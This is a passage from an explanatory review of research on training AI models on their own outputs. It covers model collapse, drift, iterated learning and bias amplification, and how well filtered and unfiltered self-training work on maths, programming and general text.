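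The erasure isn't evidence for chance either. Riis proves that it happens with an unlimited amount of text, where sampling luck plays no part. Long patterns disappear because some of the writers can't reproduce them, which is a transmission bias. Riis doesn't claim that transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave like n-gram models. Since transformers can use thousands of words of context, the same mechanism could erase only much longer patterns.

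### Model collapse and its remedies

AI researchers first encountered drift as a fault. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs. One of their examples was a bell curve repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) recount in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the curve's spread shrinks towards zero while its centre can wander arbitrarily far from the truth. Also in 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues described similar damage in image generators, which they called Model Autophagy Disorder. Herel and Mikolov (2024) found in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* that GPT-2 became repetitive after extended training on its own text.

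Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that if each generation of a simple next-token model learns only from the previous generation's samples, the model will eventually produce the same token every time in a given context. The chance that a particular token is the one that remains equals its original probability in that context, as in the Wright–Fisher model.

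These results assume that all the original data disappear after the first round. In the first collapse study, keeping 10% of the original data left only minor degradation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later showed that adding each round's outputs to the earlier data, while discarding none, also limits errors. Having some data from outside the loop matters. In Riis's model, keeping three quarters of the latest corpus each round slows drift but does not change the chance of eventual extinction, because the retained text can lose rare words too.

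Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, calculates how much real data a chain needs. Fresh real samples act like immigrants to an isolated population, and their effect depends on their number. If m real samples join each round's much larger batch of generated ones, the chain keeps about 2m / (2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real sample per round keeps two thirds and ten keep 95%, whether the batch contains two hundred items or two million. However, this measure of diversity mostly reflects common forms. A form that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 of them, so protecting it takes at least 10,000 real samples in every round.

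Developers without real data could enlarge the batches instead. Xu and colleagues treat training as a random walk whose steps shrink as the samples grow, and show that the error stays bounded if the batch size grows faster than linearly with the round number. If a chain starts with 5,000 answers and doubles the number each round, a trait found in 10% of them will typically end up within about 0.6 percentage points of where it began, but the eleventh round would require about five million answers.

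Even without these remedies, the theory predicts slow collapse for large batches. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that a word's survival time grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original data. A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and one that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive that long.

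*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term model collapse, estimates that the expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to the batch size times the entropy of the starting distribution. It concludes that total collapse poses virtually no present threat under this model. The entropy formula overstates the time for distributions with many outcomes. By a standard result in population genetics, all members of a Wright–Fisher population of size M descend from one ancestor about 2M generations back, on average, so with a batch size of M the expected time is at most about 2M rounds. The conclusion still holds, because a chain with a million samples per round would take on the order of a million rounds.

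Damage can begin long before total collapse. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) found that the entropy of its models' predictions shrank while standard validation scores still looked stable.

### Why some chains collapse within a few rounds

Drift alone does not easily explain experiments in which language models began to repeat phrases within ten rounds. *Break Step* traces one kind of rapid collapse to the random numbers used for sampling. Sampling software can start its random-number generator from a fixed seed, which makes the draws repeatable. In vLLM, a common program, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every request the same sequence of draws. If developers reuse the seed, the next round repeats those draws too.

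The experimenters fine-tuned a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 2,100 of its own texts per round and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. When all requests used the same seed in every round, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 after three rounds. It was still 0.95 when the shared seed changed every round, and 0.999 when each request had its own seed. Reusing the seed repeated the same random draws, which favoured the same words each time and so pushed the model in a consistent direction.

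Even when the shared seed changes every round, 2,100 texts carry far less information than 2,100 independent samples would. Using a simplified model, *Break Step* estimates that for a rare word at a particular position, a shared draw produces about a thousand times as much variance as independent samples. By the Wright–Fisher formula, this is equivalent to a population of about two. The data from one published collapse experiment had a similar problem. In one round, three quarters of the training examples were texts that each occurred between 54 and 60 times.

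With independent seeds, five of the eight models in *Break Step* changed slowly, as drift theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, which loss of variety can't explain because their word sequences remained diverse.

Image generators provide a clearer case of change without drift. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Stable Diffusion, restarting from the original model each time. Images deteriorated in every setting they tried. Even when 90% of the training images were real, which should have kept drift weak, a standard measure of the difference between the generated and original images doubled in six rounds.

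The setting with the largest effect was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the generator follows its text prompt. High guidance produced saturated colours and repetitive patterns over the rounds, while low guidance produced blur. Yoon and colleagues explain this with quantitative genetics, which studies continuous traits such as height, using the breeder's equation:

change in mean = heritability × (mean of selected parents − mean of all parents)

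Heritability is the fraction of the variation that parents pass on. If selected parents are 4 units above average and heritability is 0.5, the next generation's mean rises by 2 units. Yoon and colleagues treat the amount of fine detail in an image as the trait and the guidance scale as a form of selection. They prove that if selection keeps favouring one end of the range, the mean continues to move at a roughly steady rate while the variance levels off. Drift alone would reduce the variance, and the mean would not tend to move in either direction.

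The measured changes in detail matched simulations in which high guidance kept the top 5% of images and low guidance kept the lower 30%. This match supports the selection account only modestly, because Yoon and colleagues fitted the simulation to each guidance scale and focused on a trait with a clear trend. Still, the steady movement in opposite directions at high and low guidance is hard to attribute to chance.

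### Is a network really a population?

A few experiments have used trained models to test the analogy. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025), 100 chains on a simple prediction task took an average of 311 rounds to lose their first rare outcome, close to the time expected from sampling noise alone.

Gilestro found that networks depart from the Wright–Fisher model. Two small sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the model predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. It was trained on 30 kinds of handwritten digit and drew only one kind after fifteen rounds, but it kept all 30 when about 10% of the data was real. Adding one parameter to the copying step reproduced either departure. Gilestro therefore describes a real learner's behavior as Wright–Fisher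 drift plus a bias with a consistent direction.

The analogy fits large language models least well, because a network uses the same parameters for many outputs, while Riis's model keeps a separate count for each word. A network that has learned from flattering answers to essayists may also flatter poets, even if no poet appears in its latest batch. It also normally gives every answer a probability above zero, so a missing form can return. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) allows for such recoveries. It forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of rare outputs falls below a set fraction of its original level.

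The right value for M is also unclear. Every answer in the batch may provide evidence about a general tendency to flatter, but for a phrase that belongs to one unusual context, only the few answers with that context count directly. Seddik and colleagues note that a corpus with many contexts has few samples for each, which would make collapse in any one context fairly quick. However, their model learns each context separately, while a network can apply what it learns in one context to another.

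Restarting each round from the base model also undoes part of the accumulated random drift, just as mixing in a fixed share of the base model's answers would. If the base model flatters in 10% of its answers and training again closes nine tenths of the gap between that rate and the batch's, the next model will flatter in 1% of its answers even after a batch that happens to contain no flattery. With 5,000 answers per round, the rate would keep fluctuating by about 0.9 points around 10%, however many rounds the developers ran. If the base model never flatters and developers instil the trait later, flattery falls by about a tenth per round, a consistent decline that chance can't explain.

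## The case that the learner's own biases drive the change

A chain of models can change in a consistent direction without any filter if the learners do not copy their data exactly. Each learner combines what it sees with tendencies it already has. Because these tendencies act in every round and the original data enter only once, the tendencies may eventually determine what the models produce.

### Chains of learners

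Psychologists observed this effect in people before language models existed. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes a 1932 experiment in which Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl and asked them to draw it from memory. The next person saw only that drawing and had to reproduce it. After 20 repetitions, the drawing clearly showed a cat. In a more recent version, the first person saw points scattered around a falling line. After nine repetitions, the points followed a rising line. Chains that began with random points also ended with a rising line.

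Researchers call this process iterated learning. In the formal version, each learner receives data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to generate data for the next learner. For a language model, the data are the training answers and the hypothesis is whatever the trained weights represent.

The mathematics is simplest for Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) point out in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that a prior covers everything that makes some hypotheses easier to learn than others, including memory limits and experience in other areas, so it need not be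 innate. It can therefore describe the tendencies of a neural network as well as those of a person.

### Why behaviour converges to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish consider a chain of learners that share a prior, where each learner samples one hypothesis from its posterior. They prove that the probability of a learner holding hypothesis h approaches the prior probability P(h), whatever data started the chain.

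The main step is to show that a chain at the prior stays there. Suppose a learner holds each hypothesis h with probability P(h). It then produces data d with overall probability P(d), which is the average of P(d | h) over the prior. The next learner picks hypothesis h with probability

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h) Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the last holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to one. Standard results about Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, then guarantee that the chain approaches the prior from any starting point. The one condition is that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. Two languages with nothing in common, spoken without errors, would violate it, because every learner would adopt its teacher's language forever.

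The amount of data passed on in each round affects how quickly the chain converges, but not where it ends up.

### Flattery without a filter

Suppose a learner's prior about how often to flatter is worth ten imaginary answers, five with flattery and five without. The learner sees 90 real answers, nine of them flattering, and reproduces the average of its posterior:

(5 + 9) / (10 + 90) = 14%

The next learner has the same prior and sees 90 answers, of which 12.6 flatter on average. Its rate is 17.6%. With N answers per round, the general rule is

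new share = old share + 10 / (10 + N) × (50% − old share)

so with 90 answers each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 50%. Larger batches weaken the prior's influence:

| Answers per round | Expected share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 90 | 14.0% | 36.1% | 49.8% |
| 990 | 10.4% | 13.8% | 25.8% |
| 9,990 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 12.0% |

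Every answer had equal weight in training, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise. With 90 answers, the first round adds 4 percentage points to flattery's share, nearly as much as the 4.3 points from the mild filter in the earlier example. The prior alone determines whether the share rises or falls. If all ten imaginary answers were free of flattery, its share would fall by a tenth in every round.

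Developers could counter the prior by enlarging the batches. If the number of answers starts at 90 and doubles each round, the share levels off at about 17.7%. Chazelle and Wang prove that much slower growth is enough when learners choose among a finite set of distinct languages. Sample sizes that grow with the logarithm of the round number can preserve the original language indefinitely, with a probability as close to one as the designer wants.

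The example also depends on each learner starting afresh. If a single learner kept its posterior and trained on 90 of its own answers, its next rate would be (14 + 12.6) / 190, which is still 14%. Chazelle and Wang similarly remark that the memory experiments fail when one person plays every role in the chain. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to loops that restart from the original model than to loops that keep training the same model, which the zero-gradient result describes.

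### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

The outcome changes if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, each with one word that applies to some objects and not others. A learner sees one object and hears whether a speaker uses the word for it. Suppose the languages agree on half the objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the first language has a prior probability of 60%.

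In the long run, 60% of learners that pick at random speak the first language, compared with 95% of learners that always choose the most probable language. Much of the difference comes from objects on which the languages agree, which provide no evidence either way. Given such objects, a learner that picks at random chooses the first language 60% of the time, while one that picks the most probable language chooses it every time. Any prior on the first language between 50% and 95% leads to the same 95%, so a slight bias can have as much effect as a strong one.

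Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent in neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis, which would make this the more relevant case. But choosing the most probable hypothesis doesn't always exaggerate a bias. In the flattery example, the hypotheses are rates, and the most probable rate after the first batch is 13.3%. A chain of learners that each chose the most probable rate would still move towards 50%, but slightly more slowly at first.

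### Drift with a pull towards the prior

The 50% figure is an average over many chains. Any one chain keeps drifting, and in the long run it is typically about 11 percentage points from 50%.

Reali and Griffiths showed in *Words as alleles* (2010) that when Bayesian learners pass on the frequencies of competing words, the process is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of drift. In the flattery example, the 90 real answers are the finite population, and the ten imaginary ones act like mutation by repeatedly reintroducing both kinds of answer. Without the imaginary answers, only drift would remain. Gilestro found the same combination of drift and a consistent bias in trained networks.

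*Words as alleles* also shows that a model without selection among words can reproduce the S-shaped curve that new forms often follow as they spread through a language. The flattery in the earlier example, which spread under a filter, followed an S-shaped curve too, so we can't conclude from the shape of a rise that selection caused it.

Some priors favour consistency rather than any particular answer, so learners replace mixed usage with a single form, which linguists call regularisation. *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) relates regularisation to priors such as one worth only about 0.03 imaginary examples on each side. This prior averages 50% but puts most of its probability near zero or 100%. If learners with this prior pick their rates at random from the posterior, about 94% of chains will eventually flatter in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers,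 split equally between the two. Drift alone would take a trait that starts at 10% to 100% in only a tenth of chains. With 90 answers per round, though, the average rate across chains would take about a thousand rounds to get halfway from 10% to 50%.

### Self-distillation as repeated regularisation

Machine learning has a similar result. In self-distillation, developers train a model, use its predictions as the targets for a new model of the same design, and repeat. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this procedure for curve fitting. Among the functions that fit the targets to within a set error, the learner looks for the one with the lowest complexity penalty. The penalty might, for example, be higher for curves that bend sharply. Engineers call such a penalty regularisation, though linguists use the word in a different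 sense. It has the same effect as a prior that favours smooth curves.

The fitted curve is a weighted sum of basic shapes, some smooth and some wiggly. Each round multiplies each shape's weight by d / (d + c), where d is larger for shapes with a lower penalty and c depends on the permitted error. If c is 0.1, a smooth shape with a d of 1 keeps 91% of its weight each round, and a wiggly one with a d of 0.1 keeps 50%. After five rounds at the same c, the smooth shape has 62% of its original weight and the wiggly one has 3%.

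A few rounds can therefore remove noise and improve the fit, while further rounds remove real detail until the curve collapses to zero. Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the accuracy of image classifiers over more than ten rounds. Nobody filtered the predictions, and chance in sampling plays no part in the theory because each new model learns from the previous model's exact predictions. If the permitted error is zero, however, each model reproduces the last one. The bias has an effect only when the fit is imperfect, just as the prior in the flattery example has an effect only when the batch is limited.

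### Language models as iterated learners

Language models have tendencies that resemble priors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) used 50 differently worded prompts to ask models to flip a coin, and every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias. Larger models had much the same preference.

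When developers restart training from the base model in every round, the base model's behaviour is the obvious candidate for the prior. The earlier example, in which training closed nine tenths of the gap, follows the same formula as a Bayesian learner whose prior is centred on the base model's rate and counts as much as ten answers alongside 90 real ones. The comparison is limited because *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

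Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to self-improving language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They assume that each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, and conclude that the chain eventually puts all its probability on one hypothesis at a peak of the prior. In their account, a filter limits which hypotheses are eligible, and the learner's prior determines which of those the chain settles on. The two-language example doesn't support complete convergence, since about 5% of its learners continue to speak the less favoured language.

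Most of their experiments passed information through prompts, without changing any weights. In one, a model saw which combinations of objects switched on a light, inferred a rule, and wrote new examples for the next model. The experimenters created a known bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen afterwards. Under imitation alone, the probability gradually concentrated on a single rule. The final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When a program checked each proposed rule and the model revised it, the average rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. The program checked the rules against the original examples, so it also brought the starting data back in every round.

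A second experiment is more informative about how a filter and a bias compete. Models invented acronyms, and the experimenters classed those that were common English words as easy. Under imitation alone, easy acronyms made up more than 92% of the final output for four of the five starting mixtures, and 44% for the one with the fewest easy examples. When a filter passed on only hard acronyms, the models still produced easy ones 22% to 50% of the time, so the filter did not eliminate the preference.

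The only experiment that updated a network's weights used preference pairs ranked by another model, so it cannot show how imitation alone would change the weights.

### Three filters over ten rounds

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a much closer test on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten rounds, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the experimenters fine-tuned the original base model on the passages they kept. One version of the loop kept every passage, a second kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a separate evaluator scored highest. They repeated each version five times with different random seeds.

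Their main measure was compositionality, or how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. A sentence about a girl giving a bone to a dog and one about a judge giving a prize to a singer have the same roles (giver, gift and recipient) and the same grammatical pattern. The experimenters measured the distance between many pairs of sentences, first in meaning, based on such roles, and then in grammatical form. The score is the rank correlation between the two distances. It would be 1 if the pairs closest in meaning were always the closest in form, and zero if there were no relationship. Human-written collections averaged 0.43.

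| LLaMA-2 | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Round 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Round 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Round 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Discarding passages at random made no significant difference, as the selection view predicts, so the third version's benefit did not come from training on less text.

Guo and colleagues explain the rise before the fall using a theory of human language that Simon Kirby and colleagues tested in 2015. Learners favour languages they can describe compactly. General rules are more compact than long lists of exceptions, so the first few rounds make the language more systematic. But the most compact language makes very few distinctions, and only the need to communicate stops learners from simplifying that far. The evaluator took the place of this need by favouring passages that let it answer questions,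 did not contradict themselves, and kept their meaning when summarised.

Other measurements also indicate a consistent bias. Without a filter, use of irregular English verb forms fell by 43%. The models had replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third round, while the much more common "went" largely survived all ten. Regular forms also spread in German and Turkish. The five chains finished close together, with compositionality scores between 0.29 and 0.33. Drift would also remove rare forms, but it would scatter the chains. The filter slowed the regularisation but didn't stop it, as the score for regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 without a filter and to 0.71 when it kept the best 70%.

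The explanation of the early rise in compositionality is less certain. The models might only have been removing inconsistencies from human text, so the experimenters repeated the loop starting from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, and differences between random seeds could be that large.

The version without a filter also departed from plain imitation, because the models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p threshold of 0.95, and both settings favour common words and constructions. Guo and colleagues varied the temperature and found that the final score without a filter was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.31 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 1. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 removes about six tenths of the decline from the starting score of 0.41. They interpret a low temperature as a tighter bottleneck on the information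 passed between rounds, like a smaller batch. But a low temperature itself pushes the data in a consistent direction, while a smaller batch adds drift. The remaining decline at temperature 1 may reflect the learner's bias, but the default top-p truncation could also account for some of it.

A return to the base model's default behavior can't explain the decline. According to the published procedure, the base model itself wrote the first round's passages, which scored 0.43. Later models started from the same base weights, but their scores moved further from 0.43. If the chain was approaching a prior, that prior must come from how fine-tuning changes a model, or from the combination of fine-tuning and altered sampling.

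The quality filter also relied on judgments from outside the loop. Its evaluator was a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the models that wrote the passages. Size alone probably wasn't decisive, because the final score was 0.47 with Flan-T5-XL, a smaller outside evaluator from another model family. The filter's effect was about as large as that of the sampling settings. It raised the final score from 0.24 to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.5, and from 0.31 to 0.48 at 0.8.

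## Do the gains survive when the filter is removed?

Many models have become better at maths and programming by training on their own correct answers. According to the selection view, these gains come from the filter. But a model trained this way also practises the format of the task, and its answers usually come from altered sampling settings. To separate these effects, experimenters need to train a second copy of the model on similar answers with the wrong ones left in. The best-known work on filtered training mostly made other comparisons.

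### Search, hints and rejection sampling

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search explores how the game might continue after each one, usually finding a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then learns to imitate the search's moves. Since the improved network guides the next search, both become stronger as the loop repeats. Expert iteration trained a better Hex player than REINFORCE, which learns from the results of the network's own moves. Both methods favour good moves, however, so the comparison does not show what happens when a network simply copies its own unsearched moves.

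In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to written reasoning with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Each round of STaR has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. A program compares the answers with a key. When an answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.
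3. The experimenters keep the reasoning that led to correct answers. They delete the hints, as if the model had solved every problem unaided.
4. The original model trains on this set, and the resulting model writes the next round's solutions.

The hints give the filter correct answers to keep for problems that the model can't yet solve unaided. GPT-J initially solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions, but it solved 32% after one round of training with hints. Hints also meant it could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without them, it generally did poorly on longer sums until it could do the shorter ones.

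On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only worked examples. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. Training the model to give answers directly, with no reasoning, produced 60.0%. On grade-school maths, GPT-J scored 3.1% when given only worked examples, 10.1% after STaR without hints, 10.7% after STaR with hints, and 5.8% when trained to answer directly. These comparisons show that learning to reason helped, but not how much the filter contributed, because none of the models was trained on all its reasoning, right and wrong.

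One observation does suggest that the quality of the accepted reasoning matters. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes the filter 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

Zheng Yuan and colleagues introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning in 2023. It samples many solutions per problem, uses no hints and runs for a single round. Later that year Singh and colleagues extended it to several rounds and named the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between weighting samples and refitting a model to them. They used Google's PaLM 2 models to generate 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at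 most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and then fine-tuned the original model on them.

The largest model gained 6.3 percentage points on maths and 6.4 on programming. Repeated rounds helped with maths, where three ordinary rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many solutions. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round and the second lowered the score, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

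Singh and colleagues compared the model's solutions with human ones instead of with its unfiltered output. For about 5,000 maths problems, they trained one model on a human-written solution to each problem and another on a correct solution that the model had written. Training on the model's own solutions worked better. A filter for correctness can't explain this difference, since both sets of solutions were correct. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

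### Training on every answer

Lee and Liang (May 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered training in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model already trained extensively in reasoning, 53,125 maths, 26,041 science and 9,168 programming questions without answers. They trained one copy of the model on its unfiltered solutions and other copies on solutions that passed the original model's own checks, which used no answer key or outside tools.

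The model made three checks on each solution. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared this guess with the real question, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was complete and correct. Each check ran one, three or five times, and a single failure led to rejection. The experimenters also used one, four or eight candidate solutions per question, which gave nine filtered versions in each subject.

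The table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points, averaged over two held-out tests per subject. The strictest version had eight candidates and five repeats of each check.

| Subject | Starting score | No filter | Median of nine filtered versions | Strictest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 49.3% | +2.4 | +3.6 | +8.4 |
| Science | 29.7% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +5.6 |
| Programming | 41.3% | −1.6 | +2.3 | +4.2 |

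The filter mattered most in programming. Without it, the model scored 2.1 and 1.1 points below its starting point on the two tests. All nine filtered versions did better.

The model improved in maths and science even without a filter. It gained 3.0 points on AIME 2026 and 1.7 on HMMT, two sets of competition maths problems. It also gained 5.3 points on graduate-level science questions and 1.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader test. Removing the filter did little harm in science, where five of the nine filtered versions scored lower than the unfiltered one.

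The strictest version's advantage in maths may be partly luck. It scored 69.3% on AIME 2026, while the other eight filtered versions scored between 60.3% and 64.0%, and each version was trained only once. The larger gains in the abstract, of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points, are each the sum of the gains on two tests.

It's less clear why unfiltered training helped with maths and science. The experiment wasn't a pure test of imitation, because the shared procedure discarded incomplete reasoning and solutions without a final answer. The model also generated its solutions at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. These settings favour its most common answers, which would help wherever those answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues found that training on unchecked answers could improve programming too, and the next section considers whether sampling settings explain this.

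Two of Lee and Liang's other comparisons show what the filter added. In one, they trained a copy of the model on every accepted maths solution instead of only the first one accepted per question. The average gain fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points, perhaps because questions with many accepted solutions then had too much weight.

The other comparison applied the filter only while testing the original model. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem and checked them, which could take 168 calls. It scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT. The model that had trained on filtered solutions scored 69.3% and 46.0% with a single call. This fits Branwen's argument that selected text contains extra computation, which training can transfer to the weights.

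### How the gain depends on the filter's precision

Lee and Liang's filters differed in both the number and the quality of the solutions they accepted. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (July 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues separated the two and measured a filter's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

The experimenters began with a version of Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4% of 470 held-out programming problems. Every training set contained 1,300 of the model's own programs and the same reference solutions. The sets covered the same problems, but the experimenters replaced some correct programs with incorrect ones. They repeated the experiment with 23 training seeds.

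| Correct programs among the 1,300 | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. Suppose about a fifth of the model's raw programs are correct and the same relationship holds below 25%. Unfiltered training would then give a gain of about 1.5 points, a fifth of the gain from perfectly filtered training. This is a rough estimate, because an unfiltered set would also contain a different mix of problems.

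If a model simply copied the success rate in its training data, training it only on incorrect programs should make it worse. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on incorrect programs with valid syntax. Pass@1 fell by only 0.1 points, though pass@8 fell by 3.2. The reference solutions in the training set may have prevented a larger fall in pass@1, and a model can learn the expected format even from a wrong program.

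The experimenters also compared two kinds of filtering error. They hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and used spare ones to keep the training set the same size, which had no measurable effect. Replacing a quarter of the training programs with incorrect ones lowered performance by 1.6 points. A strict filter that rejects many good answers can therefore work well, provided enough remain for each problem.

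Sampling more candidates did not compensate for a poor filter. Increasing the number of candidates per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points when the filter accepted only programs that passed every test. The same increase made no clear difference when the filter accepted programs that passed at least half the tests but not all of them.

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment that came closest to an unfiltered comparison. Qwen3-14B wrote complete video games for Godot, a program for building and running games, and a strict filter accepted those that launched without errors. Three rounds of training raised the share of error-free launches on unfamiliar kinds of game from 8.8% to 42.2%.

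A more lenient check accepted 887 of 888 projects. The experimenters used it to select 67, the same number as in the first strict round, and 54 of these did not launch cleanly. After one round of training, the model's success rate was 8.6%, compared with 13.6% for the strict filter. Training on its own almost unfiltered outputs left the model where it started, which is close to what the selection view predicts. However, the training data in every round also included 111 reference projects, which may have helped hold the success rate steady.

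### Training on general text

The experiments described so far gave models questions to answer. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could improve by training on general text they had written themselves. They used versions of OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote a billion tokens and then continued training on them. Some models wrote each passage from scratch, while others continued 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

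All six chains got worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the passages began. The larger model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both models also became worse at predicting their original training text.

Continued training alone doesn't explain most of this decline. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the larger model on another billion tokens from its original corpus, it scored 65.1, compared with 64.5 after one round on text it had written from nothing.

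The experimenters also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They had the smaller model write three times as much text as they needed, then kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.

| Training text for one round | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 |
| Lowest perplexity | 59.8 |
| Middle perplexity | 59.9 |
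| Highest perplexity | 59.5 |

Two of the filters may have prevented a small decline, but none produced an improvement. Perplexity measures how typical a passage is for the model, which has little to do with whether the passage's claims are true.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on carefully designed procedures that bring in intelligence from outside the model. Their results support the narrower conclusion that generic text is a poor source of new ability. They didn't test a filter for correctness. Lee and Liang's model checked its own maths solutions and improved, although it still relied on an outside choice of questions.

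### Changing the source of the filter

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters who decides which answers are correct. Every version in their August 2026 experiment used a filter or reward, so the results can't show what would happen without one. They do show how easily chance can look like improvement.

The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 maths problems each. One version trained on solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer in eight attempts, and another on solutions that matched the true answer. A third trained on correct solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI. The third version changed the source of the solutions as well as the filter, so the model wasn't training on its own outputs. Each version kept between 220 and 251 solutions in the first round, so the third shows how much Qwen3-8B could learn from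 a similar number of better solutions.

The scores below are for 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, with 128 attempts at each. The last column counts the problems that a model solved significantly more often after training, out of the 22 that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training solutions | Run | Score before | Score after | Rarely solved problems that improved |
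|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, matching the majority answer | 1 | 18.0% | 21.3% | 2 |
| | 2 | 17.8% | 16.3% | 1 |
| | 3 | 17.9% | 18.6% | 0 |
| Own, matching the true answer | 1 | 17.7% | 19.5% | 2 |
| Larger model's, matching the true answer | 1 | 18.0% | 31.0% | 10 |
| | 2 | 17.7% | 32.4% | 11 |
| | 3 | 17.7% | 33.5% | 8 |

With the majority-vote filter, results ranged from a 1.5-point loss to a 3.3-point gain across runs that differed only in random seed. The 1.8-point gain with true answers falls within that range, so this test provides no evidence that the true answers worked better than the vote. Lee and Liang's smaller differences, such as the unfiltered model's 3.0-point gain on AIME 2026, came from single training runs, so the variation between seeds is a reason to treat them with caution too. Reinforcement learning with the majority vote as a reward broke down into repetition in all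 three AIME runs.

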